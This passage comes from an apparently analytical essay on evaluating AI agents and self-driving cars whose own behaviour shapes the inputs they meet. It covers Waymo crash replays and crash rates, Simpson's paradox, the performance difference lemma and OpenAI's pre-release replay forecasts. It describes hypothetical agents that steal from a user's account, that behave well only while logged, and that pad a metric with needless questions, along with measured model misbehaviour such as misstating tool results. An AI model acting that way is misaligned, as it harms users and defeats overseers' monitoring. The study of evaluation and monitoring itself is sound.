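Suppose logging in saves the user £1 of time. As the mistake rate approaches zero, Q becomes the best policy, because the saving outweighs the expected cost of theft. But at a real mistake rate of 1 in 1,000, logging in saves £1 and costs £10 on average. Asking is better unless mistakes happen less than once in 10,000 visits, so a test based only on the limit gives the wrong policy for this agent.

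If the rate is fixed instead, the verdict depends on which rate is chosen. Suppose slips are independent and an input counts if its probability is at least one in a million. If each slip has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an input that takes two slips to reach only just counts, and one that takes three doesn't. If each slip has a probability of 1 in 100, an input that takes three slips counts too. A developer could make a system pass by adjusting the threshold or the slip probability, without changing the system's policy.

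The kind of change matters as well as its size. Selten's test requires only that an equilibrium make sense under *some* pattern of vanishing mistakes, however odd. Roger Myerson proposed that players should be much less likely to make mistakes that hurt them a lot than mistakes that hurt them a little, since they try harder to avoid the worse ones. Fudenberg and colleagues ask which equilibria make sense in some game close to the original, such as one where players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. The answer can depend heavily on how closeness is defined. Under one definition, every Nash equilibrium in which players don't randomise survives.

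The price war shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a small chance that a price war would attract customers from other towns, giving both shops a payoff of 2, and only the newcomer knows whether it would. The newcomer plans to open only if it would. When the rival sees a new shop, it infers that a price war would be profitable and starts one. The newcomer therefore has good reason to stay out when a price war would not attract outside customers, which restores the equilibrium that Selten discarded. This works however small the chance of the unusual payoffs is, because the newcomer's opening makes the rival certain of them.

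The same problem arises with P. A change that looks small in the company's code, such as starting jobs from a saved session, puts P inside the account every time. A retraining run could change many of P's parameters and leave it just as likely to ask. "Slightly different" has no single meaning here, and an evaluator who doesn't define it can't say whether inputs from inside the account count. Two evaluators could agree on every fact about P and still disagree on whether it passes, so their verdicts wouldn't be comparable.

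The best reply is to measure the changes instead of stipulating them. A company can record how often agents take a step they normally avoid, how often staff grant the wrong permissions and how often updates change where a job begins. It can then compare P's likely rate of theft with a limit it has chosen. The test is then whether a change is likely enough to matter, rather than whether it is small. Measurement works less well for accidents that have never happened before, and for attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random.

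### A reference set for every system

Evaluators can instead give every system the same inputs, regardless of which ones it would have met on its own. They then don't have to decide how far each policy is from trouble, and they can study rare dangers more easily. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that self-driving cars would have to cover more than 10 billion miles to support statistically sound conclusions about fatal crashes. The researchers, who work for the self-driving car company Waymo, used crashes that human drivers had already had.

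The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and obtained usable records for most of them. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who would use its work or why, reconstructed how the vehicles had moved. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's system in a simulator. They left out roles that Waymo's car could not have filled, such as those of pedestrians, motorcyclists and lorry drivers. They also left out roads that Waymo had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 miles per hour. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace.

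The *initiator* is the driver who first did something surprising, and the *responder* is the one who had to react. The initiator isn't necessarily at fault. In some crashes, only one of the two roles could be simulated.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

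Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes one crash from both drivers' positions. In the real crash, a speeding driver ran a red light. When Waymo's driving system replaced that driver, it kept to the speed limit and stopped at the light. When it replaced the other driver, who had a green light, it predicted that the speeding car wouldn't stop and slowed down to let it pass.

The first simulation tests whether the system would create the danger, and the second tests whether it can cope with danger that someone else creates. As initiator, the system avoided all 52 crashes without urgent braking or steering, by doing things like stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a large enough gap. The emergency never arose in those simulations, so they give almost no evidence of how the system would handle one. The 82% figure does give such evidence, because the other driver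 makes the dangerous move whatever the system does.

P scores 100% on a test of whether it gets itself into the account, because it always asks, but 0% on a test where somebody else puts it there. An evaluator who pooled the two results in the same proportions as Waymo's simulations would give P 52 out of 91, or 57%, which would hide both its perfect record and its serious fault. Waymo's pooled result would be 84 out of 91, or 92%, and would be just as hard to interpret.

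### What the crash simulations assume

When Scanlon and colleagues put the system in the responder's place, they assumed that the other driver would not brake or swerve to avoid the crash, even if the real driver had done so. This generally makes the test harder, because drivers often try to avoid an imminent collision.

They also adjusted the timing. Suppose the original responder was driving 20 miles per hour over the limit. Waymo's system doesn't speed, so if it had started from the same place at the same time, it might have reached the junction after the danger had passed. The researchers therefore timed its approach so that the two cars would collide, or nearly so, if neither reacted. They deliberately gave the system no credit for this benefit of not speeding, and tested it on an input that its own driving might have prevented.

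A problem remains after the adjustment, because the initiator makes the same move even though the responder is now driving differently. A driver turning left might have misjudged the gap because the oncoming car was speeding, and might have waited for a car that kept to the limit. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that some of these crashes would not happen to their system for this reason. The 82% figure is therefore the share of crashes that the system avoids once the dangerous move has been made, and does not measure how often other drivers would make such moves near it.

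Other assumptions could make the system look better than it is. The police records mostly didn't show where other traffic was, so the simulated roads were emptier than the real ones and fewer vehicles could block the system's view. Some of the crashes at junctions were avoided only narrowly, so small differences in speed or position could have changed the result. The three unchanged crashes provide little evidence about the system's skill either way, because in each one another vehicle hit it from behind while it was stopped, pulling away or moving at a steady speed.

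The most serious objection to a reference set is that somebody's behaviour produced it. Waymo's set contains crashes that human drivers caused, for example by running red lights or drifting out of their lanes. It doesn't contain crashes that only a computer would cause, which Scanlon and colleagues say their study doesn't cover. The system's perfect score as initiator means that it didn't repeat these drivers' mistakes, but it might still make others. The bookkeeping example has the same problem. P would pass on a set of inputs from its own logs, which leave out the inside of the account, but would fail on a set from Q's logs, which include it.

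Evaluators can reduce this problem by drawing test scenarios from several sources. Waymo keeps a wider collection of thousands of scenarios, including conflicts from its own cars' test drives, and also runs large-scale driving simulations to look for failures peculiar to its system. A larger set also makes it harder for designers to tune a system to the test. Scanlon and colleagues recognise that such tuning is a risk when a test uses so few crashes. But no collection is guaranteed to include the mistakes of a system that hasn't been built yet.

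How the system gets to each input matters too. Waymo's researchers started the simulated car far enough back that it couldn't yet detect the other vehicle, so its own driving brought it to the scene. Pasting in a log that shows P logging in would be less realistic, because P never logs in. Starting a job with the session already open puts P in the same situation without inventing a history for it.

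### How the policy avoided the input

Reference sets can be unfair to careful systems. A driver who slows down in fog may never have to recover from a skid, and it would be strange to treat that as a gap in the driver's record. Waymo's system avoided 20 of the 32 crashes it faced as responder without any urgent manoeuvre, often just by slowing down early. Avoiding dangerous inputs can be a skill, so perhaps an evaluator should ask how a policy avoided them before deciding whether they count.

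Three versions of P would all steal if they got inside the account, but none has ever been there. The cautious version asks the user whenever a job involves money. The lucky version always tries to log in, but its password is out of date, so it has to ask. The evasive version asks only when its actions are being logged by the company, which has happened on every job so far.

| Version of P | If the company offers it permanent access | If the company stops keeping logs | If jobs start inside the account |
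|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Declines, and keeps asking | Keeps asking | Steals |
| Lucky | Accepts, and steals | Keeps trying the old password | Steals |
| Evasive | Declines while the logs continue | Logs in and steals | Steals when there is no log |

The cautious version deserves some credit, because it would still stay out of the account after several changes that the company might make. The lucky version deserves none, because its good record would end if an administrator updated the password. It resembles Nagel's example of a driver who has failed to get his brakes checked. He will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road, and has little to blame himself for otherwise, although he is equally negligent in both cases. A company deciding whether to keep using the lucky version should consider how it would behave if the password were updated.

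In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit (2015) gives a reason to value more than actual good conduct. He argues that some of the things people give each other require them to be ready to help even if circumstances change. A friend has to be attentive to your needs "robustly, not just accidentally". Someone who tells the truth only because lying has never been convenient isn't honest. By this standard, the lucky version of P isn't trustworthy, even though it has never taken any money. The cautious version is more trustworthy, but only about staying out of the account.

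One objection to Pettit is that people may value robust good conduct only because it makes good conduct more likely. If so, a company should estimate how likely each version is to steal, allowing for changes in its environment, and needn't care why it stays out. This seems right for the cautious and lucky versions, because the table already contains the relevant facts and the company only has to estimate how likely each change is. But it can't reliably estimate those probabilities for the evasive version from its record, because every job on record is one where it knew the company was watching. The reason a system stays out matters here because it determines what its record is evidence of.

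In practice, the three versions may be hard to tell apart, since all their logs show an agent that asked the user. Evaluators can still distinguish the cautious version from the lucky one by offering each a working password for a test account, because only the lucky one will log in without asking.

This won't work for the evasive version if it can tell that the test is being logged. Its policy has one rule for being in the account with a log running and another for being there without one, and the test has shown only the first. The disposition to steal looks finkish because it seems to disappear under test, but the policy hasn't changed. Lewis considers a similar case, in which a thing somehow detects a test coming and loses its disposition beforehand. His imagined opponent replies that we should ask what would have happened if the test had come without the warning. For the evasive version,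 that means testing it on an unlogged job, or on one that it can't distinguish from an unlogged job.

Evaluators might also look for what Lewis calls the *causal basis* of a disposition, which for a fragile glass is the property that would combine with a blow to make it break. He says a finkishly fragile glass has such a property, even though it would lose it when struck, because the glass would break if it were struck and kept the property. *Minkish dispositions*, a later reply, argues that Lewis's own analysis of dispositions also fails, but evaluators can look for a causal basis without a perfect definition of a disposition. If engineers could identify what in the system's parameters leads it to steal when nobody is logging its actions, they wouldn't need to convince it that logging was off.

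Even the cautious version of the agent would steal if a job started inside the account. Its caution is a reason to discount that input only if the agent has to choose to enter the account. If an administrator, an attacker or a software update can put the agent there, the company needs to know what it would do next, however carefully it has stayed out.

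## Can two systems be compared when each meets different inputs?

A company choosing between two agents may have a log from each, with different proportions of routine and risky inputs. Suppose agent A misbehaves on 1% of routine inputs and 10% of risky ones, while agent B misbehaves on 2% of routine inputs and 20% of risky ones. A is half as likely as B to misbehave on either kind. But half of A's inputs are risky, compared with a tenth of B's, so A's overall rate of misbehaviour is 5.5% and B's is 3.8%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

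We can also work out how each agent would do on the other's inputs:

| | On A's inputs (half risky) | On B's inputs (a tenth risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Agent B | 11% | 3.8% |

A does better in both columns. The overall rates in the logs, 5.5% and 3.8%, come from different columns and favour B.

### How much of the gap is due to behaviour?

A's overall rate is 1.7 percentage points higher than B's. To work out how much of this gap comes from behaviour and how much from the mix of inputs, we can start with B's 3.8% and change one at a time. Replacing B with A on B's inputs lowers the rate to 1.9%, and switching to A's inputs then raises it to 5.5%. If we switch the inputs first, the rate rises to 11%, and replacing B with A then lowers it to 5.5%.

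| Order of changes | Due to behaviour | Due to input mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, using B's mix | −1.9 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| Inputs first, using A's mix | −5.5 | +7.2 | +1.7 |

Both calculations are correct. They give different results because A's advantage is 1 point on routine inputs and 10 points on risky ones, so better behaviour matters more when more inputs are risky. Part of the change comes from behaviour and inputs changing together, and there is no arithmetic way to assign that part to either one.

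In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, studying differences between populations' overall rates, dealt with this by averaging the two mixes. Here that gives −3.7 for behaviour and +5.4 for inputs. Her method treats the agents symmetrically, but it is still a convention. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder faced the same choice in 1973, when they separately divided wage gaps between groups into a part due to workers' characteristics, such as schooling, and a part due to unequal pay for the same characteristics. The split depends on which group's pay scale the analyst uses to value those characteristics.

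Even with an agreed split, the company couldn't tell from the two logs which agent to use, because they don't show why A meets more risky inputs. Suppose each agent has done 1,000 jobs with one input per job, so A has misbehaved 55 times and B 38 times. If a manager sent A the harder jobs, the company should keep A on them, since B would have misbehaved about 110 times in A's place. But if both agents started with similar jobs and A made half of its jobs risky, for instance by requesting access it didn't need, B is the better choice.

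### Three comparisons

A company can test two agents on the same inputs, judge each on the inputs it met, or put each in the same environment and compare the total results.

Testing on the same inputs shows how the agents respond, but which agent does better can depend on the inputs the company chooses. A beats B on any mix because it is better on both routine and risky inputs. An agent that misbehaves on 1% of routine inputs and 30% of risky ones would beat B only if fewer than one input in 11 were risky. This comparison also leaves out how each agent's own behaviour affects how often it meets risky inputs.

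Practical alignment judges each agent on its own inputs. This is a reasonable way to check whether each agent meets a standard, but a poor way to rank them. An agent can even lower its rate of misbehaviour by creating harmless inputs for itself. If it steals once in every 10 inputs and then starts asking 10 unnecessary questions per theft, the 10 replies halve its rate, but the company loses just as much money.

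For the comparison in the same environment, the company starts both agents with the same kinds of job, users, tools and access rules, lets each run to the end, and adds up the costs. This comparison is well defined even though the agents may meet different inputs, because each policy induces one distribution in that environment and so has one expected total cost. Performative optimality and policy regret both compare policies this way. In practice, the company could assign jobs to A and B at random. If A then met more risky inputs, the resulting costs would count towards A's total, because they would be a consequence of choosing A.

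The company still has to decide when a run ends and how to measure different harms on one scale. The agents also mustn't interfere with each other's jobs, because if A leaves errors in a database that B uses, B's total will include some of the harm from A's mistakes.

A total can also hide things the company cares about. An agent that saves £10 on each of 1,000 jobs but steals £5,000 once comes out £5,000 ahead of an agent that does neither. Some disasters are too rare to show up in a trial. The total also doesn't measure what an agent would do on inputs it never met, so P and P*, which differ only in what they would do inside the bank account, have identical totals as long as neither gets into it.

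### The performance difference lemma

Comparing two policies' totals shows which did better, but not which decisions made the difference. The *performance difference lemma* divides the gap between the totals exactly among decisions. Christiano's low-stakes argument used a version with an aligned model as the baseline, but any policy can serve. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* credits the lemma to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), though earlier work had used it implicitly. The lemma is usually stated for endless runs in which later rewards count for less, but *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) also gives a form for runs with a fixed number of steps, which is simpler here.

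Let V(s) be the expected cost of the rest of the run if the baseline policy takes over at input s. If the new policy takes action a at s, define

D(s, a) = the cost of a now + the expected V at the next input − V(s)

So D is the extra cost of letting the new policy make this one decision before the baseline takes over. Researchers call the corresponding quantity for rewards the *advantage*. The lemma is:

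new policy's expected total cost − baseline's expected total cost = the expected sum of D(s, a) over a run of the *new* policy

The proof uses the same cancellation as Christiano's sum. Over a run of the new policy, each decision adds V at the next input and the following decision subtracts it. V after the last step is zero, so this leaves the costs incurred minus V at the first input. Averaged over runs, the costs incurred are the new policy's expected total cost, and V at the first input is the baseline's expected total cost, since both policies start with the same inputs.

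To apply this to the bookkeeping example, suppose asking the user costs 1 and going ahead costs 0. Inside the account, careful use costs 2, because someone has to check the agent's work afterwards, and misuse costs 10. P asks, so its total is 1. Q goes ahead and uses the access carefully, so its total is 2. With P as the baseline, the terms along Q's path are:

| Input | Q's action | Cost now | P's cost from the next input on | P's cost from this input on | D |
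|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | goes ahead | 0 | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Second | uses access with care | 2 | 0 | 10 | −8 |

The terms add up to +1, the correct difference, but the 9 includes the loss from a theft that never happened. The calculation puts P in control of the account after Q's first step, which makes that step look terrible. Q's second step then looks excellent because it replaces P's theft with careful work. If P's conduct inside the account caused a loss of m instead of 10, the terms would be m − 1 and 2 − m, which still add up to 1. P's rule for an input it never meets therefore affects both terms but cancels in the total.

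With Q as the baseline, P's run has only one decision. Asking adds 1 to P's total, while Q's total from the first input is 2, so the single term is 1 − 2 = −1. What P would do inside the account doesn't appear in this calculation. Like the split between behaviour and input mix, the division among decisions depends on a choice, here the baseline, that doesn't affect the total.

### When the unmet input stops cancelling

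A developer who is about to replace P with Q may have data only from P's inputs. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on training methods, splits the lemma's sum into two parts. The first weights each input by how often the old policy meets it, and the second corrects for the change in how often each input occurs. For Q compared with P, these parts are +9 and −8. With data only from P's inputs, the developer would see just the +9 and conclude that Q was much worse than it is.

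Kakade and Langford's algorithm changes the policy gradually, which keeps its inputs close to the old ones. If the agent follows Q with probability α at each input and P otherwise, its expected total cost is 1 + 9α − 8α². At α = 0.01, the increase estimated from P's inputs alone is 0.09, and the actual increase is 0.0892. At α = 1, the estimate is 9 and the actual increase is 1. Kakade and Langford prove a general guarantee with the same structure, in which the predicted improvement is proportional to α and the allowance for changed inputs grows roughly as α² when α is small.

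A small step toward a better policy can still raise the cost. If asking cost 3 instead of 1, Q would be better than P, with a total of 2 against 3. But the mixed policy would cost 3 + 7α − 8α², which is 3.62 at α = 0.1. The cost rises because the mixed policy enters the account more often but still usually follows P's bad rule there. A developer who accepted only small changes that lowered the cost would never get from P to Q by gradually mixing in Q.

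If the developer first corrected P's rule for the second input, the total would stay at 3, since P never goes there. Moving towards Q would then lower the total steadily, as 3 − α. Kakade and Langford describe this as a general weakness of training on total reward, because improvements in rarely visited situations hardly affect the total even when a good policy requires them. They suggest starting some runs in a wider range of situations, which for P would mean starting some test jobs inside the account.

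### Reweighting a log

If the company can't run the agents again, it may still be able to use A's log to estimate how often A would misbehave on B's inputs. It can do this by *importance weighting*, which means weighting each entry by the share of that kind of input among B's inputs, divided by its share among A's. Routine inputs get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and risky ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In 1,000 entries, A misbehaves on about 5 routine inputs and 50 risky ones, so its estimated misbehaviour rate on B's inputs is (5 × 1.8 + 50 × 0.2)/1,000 = 1.9%.

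The method assumes that inputs with the same label are alike. If A's risky inputs involve bank accounts and B's involve unusual invoices, A's record on bank accounts may be little help in predicting how it would handle the invoices. Narrower categories make the assumption safer but leave fewer entries in each.

Large weights make the estimates unreliable. Suppose only one of B's 1,000 inputs is risky, and the company wants to know how often B would misbehave if half were. That one input then gets a weight of 500. The estimate is about 51% if B misbehaves on it and about 1% if it doesn't, while the true figure is 11%.

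If B never meets a risky input, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero, and the log has no data on how B handles such inputs. Statisticians call this a lack of *overlap* between the two sets of inputs. The problem is worse for P and Q. P's log has nothing from inside the account, and Q's log has only what *Q* does there, so no weighting of either log can show that P would steal.

Overlap also tends to disappear in long runs, because the weights for successive actions multiply. If a policy is twice as likely as the logged one to have taken each of 20 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of about a million. Kakade and Langford give an example in which two of an agent's three actions take it away from its goal. With 50 positions in a row, an agent choosing at random would need about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. They argue that data from an agent that knew the way wouldn't solve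 the problem, because the importance weights would have to be exponentially large.

### Waymo's crash rates on real roads

Self-driving cars are a large practical case, because they and human drivers meet different roads, hours and traffic. Waymo's crash reconstructions tested its system in situations that human driving had produced. Crash rates measure how the system performs in traffic, where its own behaviour helps decide which dangers it meets.

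Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer causing a serious injury or death. It considers the mileage too low to judge fatal crashes separately. The rates for crashes with any reported injury, per million miles, are:

| Area | Waymo's cars | Human benchmark | Difference |
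|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's rate does, so the reduction in each city depends heavily on the benchmark. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts for all of Waymo's miles.

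The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leaves out freeways. Waymo then uses importance weighting to adjust for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose humans have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo's cars do two-fifths of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.6.

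*Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024) calculated such adjustments from more than 20 million miles of Waymo's driving. Depending on crash severity, the adjustment raised the human crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. These corrections mostly favour Waymo, but they are small compared with the gap it reports between its crash rate and the human rate. The overall human benchmark for injury crashes would have to be about 5.6 times too high for the gap to disappear.

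The benchmark is weighted by Waymo's own miles, so it can change when the service area does. The San Francisco benchmark for injury crashes was 7.47 per million miles in Waymo's figures to December 2025, and 6.71 six months later. Waymo doesn't give a reason on the page, but expansion into quieter areas would lower the benchmark.

Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages. *Dynamic Benchmarks* could estimate this adjustment only for San Francisco, where it changed the human crash rate by between −2% and +16%. The comparison is also limited to conditions that both humans and Waymo's cars drive in. Humans drive everywhere that Waymo's cars do, so analysts can reweight human crashes to match Waymo's roads. But Waymo's cities have hardly any snow, so reweighting its records can't show how well its cars would handle snow.

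### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 that companies had to file with the US road-safety regulator. For mileage, it used the figures Waymo publishes voluntarily, because other companies release little or none.

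Companies have to report far more minor incidents than human drivers do, so the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of 736 incidents across all companies. Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

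The overall human rate reflects where humans drive, and Los Angeles accounts for 41% of those miles but 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles instead gives 3.84, which makes Waymo's rate 67% lower, so the mix of cities hardly affects the overall result. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two Waymo crashes.

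The two comparisons adjust for different things:

| Difference | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| City or region | counties where Waymo operates | wider urban areas |
| Freeways | excluded | excluded |
| Parts of the city used | weighted by Waymo's miles | not adjusted |
| Type of vehicle | passenger vehicles only | not adjusted |
| Time of day | not adjusted | not adjusted |
| Crashes missing from police records | human injury rate raised | minor Waymo crashes removed |
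| Drunk or distracted human drivers | included | included |

These choices can make a large difference, as in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The benchmark is higher partly because Waymo multiplies the police figure by about 1.47 to allow for 32% of injury crashes going unreported. Its adjustment for location raises the benchmark further. Teoh and colleagues' figure also covers a wider region that includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself during the study. Neither source gives the contribution of each difference.

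The institute also counts fewer of Waymo's crashes as injury crashes, so its estimate for Waymo in San Francisco is 0.31 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67. Waymo's rate there is lower than human drivers' by both methods, but it is 76% lower by the institute's method and 90% lower by Waymo's.

Some differences in exposure remain in both. In the institute's data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower roads could make Waymo's record look better, but 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. Converting these percentages into crash rates requires knowing how many miles each group drove in those conditions, which Teoh and colleagues couldn't find out.

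In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but warns that the present data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. According to the study, its results may not apply to new cities or other companies.

### Which humans?

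Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they show how Waymo's cars compare with the traffic already on the road. Teoh and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to ask how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver, which neither comparison shows. Waymo says it can't produce a good crash-rate benchmark for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while impaired.

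Insurance data allow a comparison with people in newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for all drivers and 86% lower than for drivers of the latest generation of cars. For bodily injury, the reductions were 92% and 90%. The property damage figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had a claim rate about a seventh lower than that of all drivers.

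Taxi and ride-hail drivers might be a closer match, because they do similar work. Waymo says no public data currently support such a benchmark across many kinds of crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did compare driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail driving, using about a million early Waymo miles. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, while that of its competitor Cruise was much higher. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to treat Waymo's record as evidence about driverless cars in general.

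### Dangers that the car helps to create

Analysts shouldn't adjust for every difference between two drivers' inputs. If a dispatcher sends Waymo's cars into busier districts, the human benchmark should account for that, because a human doing the same job would have gone there too. But if careful driving leads to fewer emergencies, adjusting for the number of emergencies would remove some of the benefit the comparison is meant to measure. Crash rates per mile reflect both this benefit and any danger that a car creates by surprising other drivers.

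Rear-end crashes are the obvious place to look for such a danger, since a car that brakes unexpectedly may be hit from behind. Waymo reports 48% fewer injury crashes of this type than its benchmark, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes no difference, but it provides no evidence that Waymo's driving provokes such crashes.

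*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studies several companies' driverless cars by comparing the types of crash they have, without using mileage. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, the driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human-driven vehicles, the ratio is one to one. Crash researchers sometimes use the number of times a vehicle is struck as a stand-in for how much it drives, a method called *quasi-induced exposure*.

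This works only if how a vehicle drives doesn't affect how often others hit it. If driverless cars braked abruptly and other drivers hit them more often as a result, the ratio would fall and the cars would look less likely to hit others, even if they hit others just as often per mile. Jang acknowledges the problem but finds no sign of it, because driverless cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact slightly less often than human-driven ones. This is weak evidence, because a car can be hit while it is still braking. Driverless cars' lower rate of being hit from behind per mile is better evidence, because it doesn't use struck vehicles to measure exposure.

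About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's driverless crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang finds that 66% of human crashes in the comparison involved an injury, against 28% of all driverless crashes and 44% of those with someone on board. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the gap, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone involved, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which don't depend on whether anyone was in its car, also fell by 82%. Analysts should adjust for occupancy when comparing how well two drivers handle a crash, but not when comparing total injuries, because having fewer people in cars does reduce the number hurt.

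Crashes per mile don't measure total crashes, because a robotaxi service can change how many miles people and cars travel. Teoh and colleagues point out that additional traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of exposing fewer people to crashes. Waymo argues that overall traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but the break-even point depends on what the trips replace. If Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% below the human rate, it could drive about 5.6 miles, including empty miles, for each human-driven mile it replaces before injury crashes increased. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, every mile adds some risk of a crash.

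## How much do a language model's own inputs change its measured behaviour?

Waymo's crash rates describe cars that have already driven on the roads in question. A developer deciding whether to release a language model has to judge it before it has any record in use. The developer can test how the new model would continue the previous model's conversations, but this doesn't directly show which conversations the new model would have had.

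### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI simulates a new model's deployment before release. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with an old model, Y, and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model, X, then writes the next answer, and an automated grader checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. Because X writes the answers, OpenAI doesn't have to estimate X's behaviour from Y's answers, as importance weighting would require.

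The notation X → Y means that model X answers in contexts produced under model Y, and r(X → Y) is the share of those answers that show a given misbehaviour. The rate of that misbehaviour when people actually use X is r(X). Before release, r(X → Y) serves as the forecast of r(X).

In the bookkeeping example, such a forecast can be too high. If the contexts come from Q's log, half of them are inside the bank account. P would steal in those, so r(P → Q) is 50%, although r(P) is zero. The forecast can also be too low. A policy that logs in and then steals misbehaves on half of its own inputs but on none of P's, because P's log contains only the first input.

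Williams and colleagues measured the error for real models using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which involved four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as misstating what a tool had returned. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe ordinary chat.

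Using real contexts instead of invented ones also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether records of its behaviour came from a test, they classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of records in every group of traditional evaluations. A policy like the evasive version of P, which behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched, would therefore be less likely to pass a replay than a traditional test.

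### How accurate were the forecasts?

The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
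| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecast was for a large fall in the rate, but it more than tripled.

Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Across three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by at least 1.5-fold, and replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right for 7. When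 smaller changes are included, replay was right for 20 of 27 and the usual test for 16.

Replay had more difficulty beating the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would do better. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the counts they later observed. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which made "no change" a good forecast. Judged by the ratio between forecast and outcome, replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't use this pattern to decide when to trust replay, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

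The researchers also improved their method and updated the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the rival forecasts, and both errors had favoured replay.

### Separating the contexts from the test environment

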